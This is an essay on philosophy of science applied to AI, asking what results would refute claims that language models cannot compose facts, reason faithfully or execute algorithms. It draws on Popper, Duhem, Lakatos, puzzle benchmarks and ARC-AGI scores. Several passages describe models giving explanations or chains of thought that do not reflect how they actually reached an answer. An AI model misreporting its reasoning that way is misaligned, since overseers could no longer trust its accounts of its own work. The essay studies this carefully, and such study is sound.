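# What would refute the claim that language models lack compositional reasoning, faithful reasoning and algorithmic execution

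## The three claims and the idea of refutation

Researchers disagree about whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reason when they answer questions, write code and work through mathematics. Much of the argument is over claims that the models cannot combine known parts into new wholes, do not reason in the way their explanations describe, and do not carry out algorithms. A dispute from 2025 shows what can happen when nobody has agreed beforehand what would refute such a claim.

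In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported that leading models failed completely on the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzle grew past a certain size. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 moves for three disks and 255 for eight. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that the result was devastating, because a first-year student can write a program that solves the puzzle and these systems could not solve it reliably. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had the method but had stopped short of writing out every move. When he asked them for a short program that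 prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always produced a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Marcus and Lawsen largely agreed about what the models had output but disagreed about what it meant.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most developers then train it further on particular tasks.

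A forward pass is one run of the network, from input to next token. The input goes through a fixed number of layers, one after another, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or the product of two 20-digit numbers. To generate longer text, software adds each new token to the input and runs the network again.

Because of this loop, whatever the model has already written becomes part of its input. If it has to work out 47 × 36 and first writes that 47 × 6 = 282, later passes can use the 282. Intermediate text written before the answer is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers; Shojaee and colleagues give OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. The phrase "the model's reasoning" can refer to this text, which anyone can read if the company displays it, or to the calculation inside the forward passes, which nobody can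 read without special methods. A lot of confusion comes from switching between these two meanings.

### The three claims

Compositional reasoning is solving a new problem by combining parts and rules that are each already mastered. For example, a person who knows that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is on the Vistula can work out which river her birthplace is on, even if they have never seen the question before. According to the first claim, language models cannot do this even when they can produce each fact separately, and when they seem to do it, their training data included the combination or something close to it. Marcus has argued a more general version since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to fail outside it.

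Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. Suppose a model compares two job applications, picks the first and explains that this applicant has more experience. If someone swaps the order of the applications, changes nothing else, and the model again picks the one listed first, then experience was not the real reason, even though it sounded sensible. People who claim that models lack faithful reasoning say that the reasons models give are generally unfaithful in this way.

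Algorithmic execution is carrying out a defined procedure step by step. In long multiplication, for example, one finds 47 × 36 by multiplying 47 by 6 to get 282, then 47 by 30 to get 1,410, carrying digits where necessary, and adding the results to get 1,692. The procedure stays the same for longer numbers, though the number of single-digit products grows from 4 for a pair of two-digit numbers to 400 for a pair of 20-digit numbers. Someone who knows the procedure can therefore multiply longer numbers than they have practised with. The claim is that language models have no such procedure, and Shojaee and colleagues came close to it when they wrote that reasoning models "fail to use explicit algorithms".

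All of these are incapacity claims, that is, claims that language models lack some ability.

### What a claim has to forbid

The philosopher Karl Popper (1963) wrote in *Science as Falsification* that he began asking in 1919 what makes a theory scientific. He was contrasting Einstein's physics with the psychology of Freud and Adler. Relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed very unlikely on the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he thought no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis, and that he considered this its weakness.

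Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule something out. "All As are X" means the same as "no A is not-X", so a single A that is not X makes it false. The law of conservation of energy can be written in this second form as "there is no perpetual motion machine". A single working machine would refute the law, which failed attempts to build one can never prove.

"No language model can carry out long multiplication" has this form. A thousand failures do not prove it, since the next model might succeed, but one genuine success refutes it. That success would also prove the opposite claim, that some language model can do it, which no number of failures could refute. Denying an ability is therefore logically riskier than asserting one, and on Popper's view this counts in the denial's favour as a scientific claim. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims of the opposite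 kind, reports of language models making scientific discoveries, also fail Popper's test. His reasons are mostly practical. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a discovery is new, companies keep changing the models, and failed attempts are seldom published.

Even a claim that is refutable in form can become irrefutable through the way people defend it. Suppose a critic counts every failure by a model as evidence of incapacity and calls every success mere pattern matching. Nothing a model could output would then count against the critic's claim, which is the position Popper assigned to psychoanalysis. An admirer of the models who blames every failure on a badly worded question makes the opposite claim irrefutable in the same way. Popper thought that Marxism had gone wrong in a related way. It began with real predictions, and when these failed, its followers added assumptions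 only to save the theory.

His remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". A refutation criterion is a result, chosen in advance, that would show a claim to be false. For long multiplication, it might specify the length of the numbers, the number of problems, the share of correct answers required and whether the model may use a calculator. A critic who agrees to the criterion before the test cannot afterwards dismiss multiplication as irrelevant.

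### The Duhem-Quine problem

Even when a criterion is fixed in advance, a failed prediction does not by itself show which assumption is wrong, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued at the start of the twentieth century. A hypothesis alone implies nothing observable, so to get a prediction a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives Duhem's example. The theory of the time implied that light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, and slower if it consists of waves. Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle hypothesis. He held that it showed only a mistake somewhere in the whole system from which Newton's followers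 derived their prediction.

Foucault's apparatus produced a greenish spot to the right of a whitish spot, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Everything about speed, including the claim that light is faster in air, came from background theory.

The logic is short. Let H be the claim under test, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions (whatever else must hold for the result to bear on H) and O the predicted observation:

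If H, A₁, …, Aₙ are all true, then O happens.
O does not happen.
So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

For the Tower of Hanoi, H was that the model can carry out the procedure, and O was a correct list of moves. The auxiliary assumptions included that the puzzle has a solution, that the list fits within the maximum answer length, that the model finishes the list, and that the grading program recognises a correct list. When the model did not produce a correct list, Marcus gave up H, and Lawsen gave up the assumption that the model would finish the list. Lawsen also showed that the assumption that a solution exists was plainly false for some versions of another Apple puzzle, which involves getting pairs of people across a river. With a boat for three, that puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple group had scored models as failing at it.

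A success can be questioned in the same way, which people who rely on a single impressive example tend to forget. Here H is the claim that a model cannot combine facts, and the prediction is that it will fail on the question about Marie Curie and the river. If it answers "the Vistula", this counts against H only if the training text did not already contain the combination, the model had no search engine, and it did not just guess a famous Polish river. The first assumption is very hard to check without searching the training data, so Mossel's complaint that outsiders cannot search it applies here too.

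When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in another assumption used to make the prediction, and the history of astronomy has examples of both. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later showed that the fault lay in Newton's theory.

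The puzzle dispute also produced evidence for both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the river puzzle using only solvable cases. The model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved even very large ones, though it had trouble with a few small cases that leave little room for manoeuvre. For that puzzle, the auxiliary assumption that the cases were solvable had been at fault. They also asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. Success still fell away at around eight disks, so answer length was not the whole explanation, at least for that model.

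The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine took Duhem's point much further, arguing that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of their other beliefs. Someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but who sees none there, can decide that this is a different street or, if necessary, that they are hallucinating. Quine did not recommend this, and thought that people ordinarily make the smallest change that will do. But strictly speaking he was right, so no experiment can force anyone to give up an incapacity claim.

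Popper anticipated much of this. He accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, because the measurement may be wrong. He compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and may later have to overturn. The same applies to a test of a language model. Its designers can list the auxiliary assumptions beforehand and check as many as possible separately, for example by confirming that each puzzle has a solution or by running correct answers through the grading program. Anyone who then rejects the result has to say which assumption failed and, ideally, what further test would show it.

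### Competence and performance

One auxiliary assumption is that what a system does on a particular occasion shows what it can do. This assumption causes so much trouble that it has its own terminology.

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of the language in concrete situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, even when the speakers know the language well. Chomsky therefore studied an ideal speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction and random error, and treated real speech as evidence, often poor evidence, of the rules the speaker has mastered. In discussions of language models, the meaning of competence has shifted somewhat, and the word usually refers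 to an underlying ability rather than to what a model outputs on particular occasions.

The distinction matters for long tasks because small error rates compound. Suppose a system has learned the Hanoi procedure but makes a random error on one move in a thousand and never corrects itself. Its chance of finishing T moves without an error is 0.999 to the power T (Lawsen makes the same calculation for tokens). That is about 77 per cent for eight disks, which take 255 moves, and under 2 per cent for twelve disks, which take 4,095. The rate of complete solutions falls even though the system has learned the procedure equally well in both cases.

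The explanation that models fail through random slips can be tested. If a model slips at a constant rate, its first mistake should not tend to come earlier just because the tower has more disks. But one model that Shojaee and colleagues tested made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve. This is evidence against a constant rate of random slips, at least for that model.

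Marcus objects that people often fail at such puzzles because they run out of memory, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory should not have the same excuse. But most of those gigabytes hold what the model learned in training. To keep track of a half-finished puzzle, the model has only the text so far and whatever its layers can work out from it. Marcus is still right to ask for more than an excuse. Anyone who blames performance for a failure should name the limit responsible and show that the failure goes away when the limit is removed. The experiment with a few moves at a time was an attempt to do this for answer length.

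Performance can also exceed competence. A pupil who has memorized the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 will score full marks on a test that goes no further, but may have no idea how to multiply 47 by 36.

### Why the claims need separate criteria

The three claims need separate tests because a model can have one of the abilities without the others.

Suppose a model correctly answers 47 × 36 without a chain of thought and, when asked how, describes the carrying method taught in school. That description may be false, since the network may have recalled the product from its training text or used some numerical shortcut. Chomsky similarly remarked that speakers follow grammatical rules they are not aware of, and that their reports about their own competence may be wrong. A false account of the multiplication doesn't prove that the model cannot multiply, just as a false account of English grammar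 doesn't prove that the person giving it cannot speak English.

The model might instead write out every step: 282, then 1,410, then 1,692. These steps match the school algorithm, and later passes can use the earlier rows. But forward passes produced each row, and the computation inside them may be nothing like carrying a digit. The written steps also may not have led to the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose work Marcus summarises, has found that chains of thought do not always correspond to what models do, and that a wrong answer sometimes follows steps that appear correct.

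If outputs are the standard, a perfect score on thousands of multiplications of random 20-digit numbers, with no calculator, would therefore be very strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot execute the algorithm. It would not show whether the network follows the school method internally. Researchers would have to examine the calculation inside the forward passes to find that out. The score also would not show that the model's account of its own method is true. Testing that takes an experiment more like the swapped job applications, in which researchers change the suspected cause, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes.

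## How to word an incapacity claim so that it can be refuted

"Language models cannot multiply" sounds like something one experiment could settle. But one person may have in mind a network that answers at once, and another a product such as ChatGPT, which can write a program and run it. They could both accept the sentence, watch the same test and disagree about the result. A more careful critic might write:

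> No transformer language model released before 2027 can correctly multiply at least 95 per cent of 1,000 random pairs of 20-digit numbers without tools and within 50,000 tokens.

This may already be false, but anyone with access to the models could find out in a day or two.

### The parts of a testable claim

An incapacity claim needs a date because "language models" includes models that nobody has built yet. A critic who leaves out the date is making a prediction about all future models, which requires an argument as well as test results.

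The words "without tools" fix the system boundary, which determines whether the model under test is a single forward pass, the model with its chain of thought, or the model with tools and surrounding software. Moving the boundary can change a score more than changing the model does. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, a model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol struggled partly because the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, discarded the model's private reasoning and dropped the oldest parts of a long session. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that every customer can use as fair, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. The harness still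 makes a large difference for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing long sessions. Astra's score would refute the claim "No model can reach 90 per cent" on the second harness but not on the first.

The claim includes a limit of 50,000 tokens because reasoning models tend to do better when they write more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the same model at several levels of reasoning effort, and its score typically rises with effort and then levels off. Without a limit, a defender of the model can answer every failure by asking for more tokens.

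The claim also needs to specify a task family, meaning all the problems that one rule governs, at every size and in every equivalent wording. "47 × 36", "forty-seven times thirty-six" and a question about 47 crates of 36 bottles all belong to multiplication. A critic who tests only problems written in numerals should say so. The critic can set the success rate at 95 or 99 per cent, as long as they choose it before seeing the results.

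The sample claim doesn't compare models with people, but many incapacity claims do, if only by calling human reasoning "genuine". Those claims need to specify which people they mean and what help those people get.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) claims that reasoning models produce good reasoning but can fail badly at evaluating it, which is much easier to test than the usual incapacity claims. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and put a trivial flaw into the reasoning, leaving the right answer in place. They proposed that the right answer misleads the model into approving the steps. When they altered the model's internal representation of that answer, many of its verdicts flipped. If a model caught such flaws about as reliably as it solved the problems, the claim would be refuted for that model. If altering the representation had changed nothing, that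 would have counted against the proposed explanation, even though the failures were real.

### Four strengths of claim

People who say that models "cannot" do something may mean at least four different things.

| Strength | Applied to long multiplication | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible for the architecture | No setting of a transformer's internal numbers would make it multiply correctly | One transformer that multiplies correctly, however anyone obtained it |
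| Not learned by present training | Ordinary training does not lead to such a setting | One ordinarily trained model that multiplies correctly |
| Unreliable | Models get some products right but too many wrong | An error rate below an agreed limit on newly drawn problems |
| Wrong mechanism | Models get products right by something other than a multiplication procedure | Evidence from inside the network of a procedure that both sides had agreed would count |

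Even a tiny network with no practical use can refute a claim of impossibility, whether someone trained it only on arithmetic or set its weights by hand. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, cites an example from causal reasoning. Vashishtha and colleagues trained a transformer with only 67 million parameters from scratch on artificial examples of causal rules, and it outperformed models with billions. Zhang concludes that transformers can apply rules directly when the training is clean enough. The result rules out impossibility for those rules, but ordinary training on internet text may still fail to teach them.

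A claim that an ability is "not learned by present training" needs a date even more than the other claims do, because training methods change every few months. A claim that models are "unreliable" needs a number, such as an error rate, because a single success or mistake can't settle it.

A perfect score cannot refute the claim that a model reaches its answers by the wrong mechanism. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises this doubt. The essayist admits that quotation marks around "reasoning" may now look churlish, since an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but still does not know how else to express the doubt. More solved problems will not remove it, so anyone who holds it has to say which mechanism would count as the right one before researchers look inside the network. Otherwise, they can reject whatever the researchers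 find.

### The problem of logical form

A single success refutes "no model can do X" if X is one feat, such as proving a particular theorem. Multiplication is an unlimited supply of problems, and this causes trouble. Suppose that being competent means being right about all of them. For a model m and a task family F:

m is competent at F: for every problem x in F, m answers x correctly.
m lacks competence at F: for at least one problem x in F, m answers x incorrectly.

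One wrong product now proves the claim that the model lacks competence, but no finite number of right ones can refute it, because F is infinite and the model might get the next problem wrong. This reverses the situation that made denials of ability attractive to Popper, in which a single success could refute the denial.

If competence required a correct answer on every input, nothing would be competent. A pocket calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, every physical computer eventually runs out of memory, and people forget to carry. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a related point in 1982 with an invented operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly like a person who follows the rule for quus, but we would not conclude from this that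 they cannot add.

Zhang comes close to the impossible standard in writing that "true algorithms execute for any valid input". A proof in the appendix also relies on unlimited inputs. It concerns a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which do part of the computation in each layer. With the usual kind of artificial neuron, such a block computes a piecewise linear function, one made of flat pieces joined at the edges. The function xy is curved (its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, and that of a flat piece is 0), so no finite number of flat pieces can equal it over an unbounded domain. This is correct, but 20-digit whole numbers form a finite set, and a piecewise linear function can pass exactly through any finite set of points. It might need an absurd number of pieces and might amount to a lookup table, but neither objection shows that the task is impossible.

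The usual solution is to limit the family of problems and accept a small error rate, which gives a test that could refute either side's claim. If a model's true error rate on random problems is p, its chance of getting N of them all right is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N. So after 3,000 correct answers in a row, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about one in a thousand for problems drawn in the same way.

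It does not cover longer numbers, which are often what the critic cares about. To test those, the two sides can agree on a series of lengths, say 20, 40 and 80 digits, and on how fast accuracy may fall if the only cause is that more steps give more chances for an occasional error. A sudden collapse in accuracy just beyond the lengths common in training would support the critic.

Arguments often go wrong because someone changes the form of the claim partway through. A critic says that models cannot multiply, sees one do it, and replies that models still make mistakes. That may be true, but it is about reliability, and the original claim was about impossibility. Enthusiasts make the opposite switch when they show one correct answer and conclude that the model can multiply reliably.

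### Zhang's "Comprehension Without Competence"

Zhang's paper is a good test case because it contains an ambitious theory, a statement of scope and a list of predictions. It begins with a slip that became famous online. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 picked 9.11. When asked how to compare decimals, it gave the correct method, and even got the same comparison right as a worked example. Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome" and proposes three causes:

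- A token such as "9.11" picks up associations from every context in which it occurs, including dates and software versions, so the model does not treat it purely as a number.
- Feed-forward blocks store patterns from training and do not carry out exact operations.
- Next-token prediction treats the description of a procedure and its execution as two more kinds of text, so learning one does not bring the other under control.

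All four strengths of claim appear in the paper. The statement that models explain principles "without reliably applying them" is a claim about reliability. The statement that feed-forward blocks face an "architectural impossibility" is a claim about architecture. The third cause is a claim about training. Zhang also makes a claim about mechanism, suggesting that what look like arithmetic circuits inside networks may be coordinated pattern matching. A result that refuted one of these claims might not refute the other three.

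Calling a limit fundamental requires more evidence than reporting a failure. Failures on a few toy problems are weak evidence, because many past failures of neural networks disappeared with larger models and more work. The critic needs a theorem that applies to real models, or a strong trend across many of them. The critic should also be able to explain why the limit has not stopped models from writing working software, and where it will matter. Since researchers will try to remove the limit, the critic also needs a reason to expect them to fail.

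Zhang words the claim in a more refutable way than most critics do. The theory explains both fluency and failure as products of pattern completion, and Zhang is pessimistic because, on this account, the causes of failure follow from next-token prediction itself. The evidence is weaker than the theory, since much of it comes from the internal representations of one fairly small model, LLaMA2-7B, and the layer-by-layer analysis of arithmetic uses ten examples per operation.

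Zhang predicts that the syndrome "will persist across model families and scales" unless the architecture changes fundamentally. But the limitations section restricts the analysis to models "without access to external tools or explicit reasoning scaffolds". Zhang says reasoning models "likely face similar constraints" but leaves testing this to future work. When a model succeeds by writing out its steps or using a calculator, Zhang calls the method "compensatory rather than curative".

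It is legitimate to limit a claim to networks that must answer without writing anything down, and Zhang stated this restriction in the original paper rather than adding it after the counterexample. But Zhang does not apply it consistently. In the paper's multiplication experiment, models wrote out their steps. The closing warnings concern medicine and law, where a buyer would get the whole product, including its chain of thought and probably tools. One of the paper's most striking pieces of evidence, a collapse on the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model.

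### ARC-AGI-2 and the difference between revision and rescue

An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rules that turn the first grid of each pair into the second and apply them to a new grid. Several rules usually interact, so the benchmark is partly a test of compositional reasoning. Zhang noted that o3 scored 87.5 per cent on the easier ARC-AGI-1 but under 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Zhang wrote that the drop came where pattern recognition no longer works and tasks require "genuine rule discovery", and that it exposed the limits of the architecture.

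Scores have since risen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of a public competition that closed in November 2025 reached 24 per cent. At about that time, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, a company called Poetiq then reported 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 running inside Poetiq's own software, though not yet on ARC Prize's official test. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent, which only matched earlier top scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

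This leaves o3's score intact but undermines the inference from that score to a conclusion about the architecture, assuming that the newer models are still transformers, which outsiders cannot fully check. Both o3 and Opus 5 reason at length before answering, so a defender of Zhang cannot use that as a reason to exclude only Opus 5 from the stated scope. If o3's failure was evidence about the architecture, Opus 5's success is too.

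Zhang's claim about models that answer without a chain of thought has not been refuted. ARC Prize lists these models separately, and a high ARC-AGI-2 score from one of them would be strong evidence against the claim. The scores also don't show whether instructions and execution occupy separate regions of the network.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test that helps decide how much a critic may change a claim after a result like this. He accepted that scientists protect their central ideas by changing auxiliary assumptions. He called a change progressive if it leads to a new prediction and at least some of what it predicts turns out to be true. A change that only accounts for the awkward result is ad hoc, and a theory that survives through such changes is degenerating. By this test, proposing Neptune was progressive, but proposing Vulcan was not.

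The obvious defense of Zhang is that developers have trained their models on similar puzzles, so ARC-AGI-2 is now a familiar pattern. This defense need not be ad hoc, because it predicts that models will do badly when the format is new. Zhang had already listed a similar prediction in 2025, writing that generalization to novel formats "should consistently fail" while variations on familiar ones succeed. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and none of the leading models reached 1 per cent, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, although people had solved all 135 of its games. The prediction seems to have come true, but ARC-AGI-3 also penalizes wasted moves, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

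In July, Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize attributed the score to better logical reasoning. But The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 roughly tied with two rivals. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A sceptic about compositional reasoning would expect that result, although it is only one game.

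In September Astra reached 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, even on the standard harness. A defender of the incapacity claim can now count ARC-AGI-3 as a familiar format and wait for the next new one. The claim would then be that models do badly on a new kind of puzzle until developers have had some months to train for it. That claim is testable and may well be true, but it is about training. Anyone who still calls it a limit of the architecture is rescuing the original claim in the way Lakatos objected to.

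Zhang revises the claim more fairly in response to another counterexample. McLeish and colleagues had shown that transformers do arithmetic much better when researchers change how the network represents numbers. Zhang replies that this supports the theory, because those models were trained only on arithmetic and never had to represent "9.11" as a date or a software version as well as a number. Although this reply sounds suspiciously convenient, Zhang makes it testable by predicting that models trained only on arithmetic will arrange numbers internally in a more orderly way than general-purpose models do.

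### Claims that are true by definition

No test can refute an argument whose terms are defined in a way that rules out counterexamples. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) may contain such an argument. Højer starts from the fact that a model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text in its context window, which has a maximum length L. This makes the model a Markov chain of order L, with a kernel κ that maps each context x to probabilities for the next token. Højer argues that what people call reasoning is only a set of statistical regularities in this kernel.

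He defines two ways to measure the regularities. If t is a change that preserves the logic of a text, such as swapping one name for another, the probabilities before and after should differ by at most a small amount ε. And if y follows from x by a logical rule, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε
κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

The second measure needs some repair, because a perfect logician who states one conclusion at a time would fail it. B and C both follow from "A", "if A then B" and "if A then C", but they cannot both have a probability above one half of being stated next. Once this is fixed, a critic could use both measures as refutation criteria by naming values of ε and δ and agreeing to withdraw the claim if a model did better.

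Højer does not allow this, writing that such measurements "would do no more than illustrate the stability" of the kernel. Yet when an irrelevant change alters the meaning of a model's answer, he says that its apparent reasoning "surely reflects data-induced regularities rather than logical inference". He therefore treats failure as evidence against reasoning without treating success as evidence for it.

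One way to check whether an incapacity claim is true by definition is to apply the argument for it to a system that plainly has the capacity. A theorem-proving program on an ordinary computer has finite memory, and a fixed rule takes it from each state to the next, so it too is a Markov chain, with transition probabilities that are all 0 or 1. If being a Markov chain ruled out logical reasoning, the theorem prover could not reason logically either, so being a Markov chain does not show that a language model lacks logical reasoning.

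Højer's better premise is that training rewards a model for matching its data, and that this process doesn't guarantee logical consistency. This seems right about present models, and it isn't true by definition. But lacking the guarantee doesn't show that a model can't reason, since people lack it too. Højer also proposes saying "inference" instead of "reasoning". This recommendation about wording may be more or less useful, but an experiment can't refute it.

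Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, take the opposite approach and ask researchers to define reasoning before they measure it. They complain that missing definitions allow people to move the goalposts. In their own definition, reasoning is a process in which a system repeatedly applies rules to its earlier beliefs and current evidence. At step t, the new belief is

Bₜ = r(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

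where E is the evidence and r is one of the system's rules. The process is valid if the system applies its rules exactly, whether or not it chose good ones. A system that talks like a reasoner without such a process inside is a "reasoning zombie". Right answers cannot show that a model is not one, so "models do not reason" becomes a claim about mechanism, with the required mechanism stated. They do not try to settle whether current models meet it.

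Their definition carries the opposite risk. They let a rule be almost anything, including a learned function or a decision boundary, and they apply the definition to next-token prediction as one special case. Someone could then say that a language model reasons by definition, because it applies one enormous rule, its own network, exactly and at every step. A tester therefore has to name particular rules, such as those of long multiplication, and look for them in the network. The tester also has to set a tolerance for "exactly", or one slip in a thousand steps would disqualify a system that otherwise reasons.

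### Claims that models do reason

To make reports of reasoning and discovery by language models refutable, Mossel asks for four things to be public: the training algorithm, the training data with an effective search tool, the finished model, and the full transcript of what people typed. Without the transcript, a reader cannot tell how much of a discovery came from the scientists' hints. He also wants to know what the same researchers would have achieved without the model, so he asks teams that claim greater efficiency to list who worked on the project and how much effort and what resources they used.

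These demands are reasonable for a one-off discovery. If a model produces a proof that resembles an old paper in another language, whether the proof counts as a discovery depends on whether the paper was in the training data.

The demands are harder to justify for task families that a computer can generate. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain, so a tester who draws 1,000 at random knows without searching the data that the model has not memorized the answers. The prompts are short enough to publish in full. Several companies release models that people can download and keep, so others can repeat the test on the same model even if the company later changes it. Testing a claim about what a model can do on new random problems therefore requires much less than Mossel's four items, which would be needed to show where an ability came from.

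### Comparing models with people

A claim that models lack an ability people have depends on the human standard used, and researchers can set that standard very differently. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two untrained people solved each task, out of between two and ten who tried it. The average test-taker, however, scored 60 per cent. Poetiq's 75 per cent was therefore above the average test-taker's score but below the panel's collective score of 100 per cent. On ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks, and together they solved all of them.

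According to The Decoder, ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with the second-best of ten first-time players on each game. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that finishes a level in 100 actions when the person needed 10 scores 1 per cent. A model can therefore score below 1 per cent overall and still have solved some levels slowly. ARC Prize uses this formula to discourage trying every possible action, but most ordinary players would also score below 100 per cent.

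The test conditions matter as much as the choice of people. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that a difference in results shows a difference in ability only if both sides worked under similar constraints. In one of his examples, image-recognition programs confidently label pictures that look like meaningless static to people. When he and a colleague asked people to pick the program's label for such pictures from a short list, they often guessed correctly. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision arose because people can normally answer "that's just static" and the program cannot.

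The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), which describes two mistakes. The first is to assume that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack the ability, ignoring other causes that we routinely allow for in people, such as an awkward question format or too little room to write. The second is to discount a model's human-level performance because it uses a different method. That method may turn out to be worse and fail on new problems, but someone has to show this.

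One grammar test compared models and people under unequal conditions. Researchers had found that models did worse than people on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions and practice while the models had received neither. When he put a few worked examples into the prompt, large models did as well as people or better.

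For multiplication, the fair comparison with people depends on whether the system being tested includes a chain of thought. A model that has to give the product of two 10-digit numbers in a single forward pass is roughly like a person who must answer at once, without paper. Very few people could do this, and nobody concludes that the rest do not know how to multiply. A model with a chain of thought is more like a person with pencil and paper, who can be expected to get the right answer with enough patience.

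## What impossibility proofs rule out

An experiment can test only the models that exist, whereas a proof can cover every possible setting of a network's internal numbers, including settings that no training has ever produced. Anyone who claims that a task is impossible for the architecture, the first of the four strengths of claim, therefore needs a proof. It will have this form:

If a system satisfies assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, it cannot do X.

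If an impossibility proof is correct, no experiment can refute its theorem. But the theorem applies to ChatGPT only if ChatGPT satisfies its assumptions. If ChatGPT violates one of them, the proof doesn't establish the conclusion for ChatGPT. The assumptions usually concern the number of layers, the precision of the arithmetic, the length of the input, and whether the network can generate intermediate text before its final answer.

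### Two functions and one layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved a limit on transformers' ability to answer questions that require combining two facts. The prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. If g maps a person to their mother and f maps a person to their profession, the answer is f(g(John)).

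Suppose that f and g each have n possible inputs and n possible outputs. A transformer layer gathers information from other tokens through components called attention heads. Let it have H heads, each of which outputs d numbers with p bits of precision. Then a single layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The right-hand side is the amount of information in f. There are nⁿ possible functions, so it takes n log₂ n bits to say which one the prompt describes.

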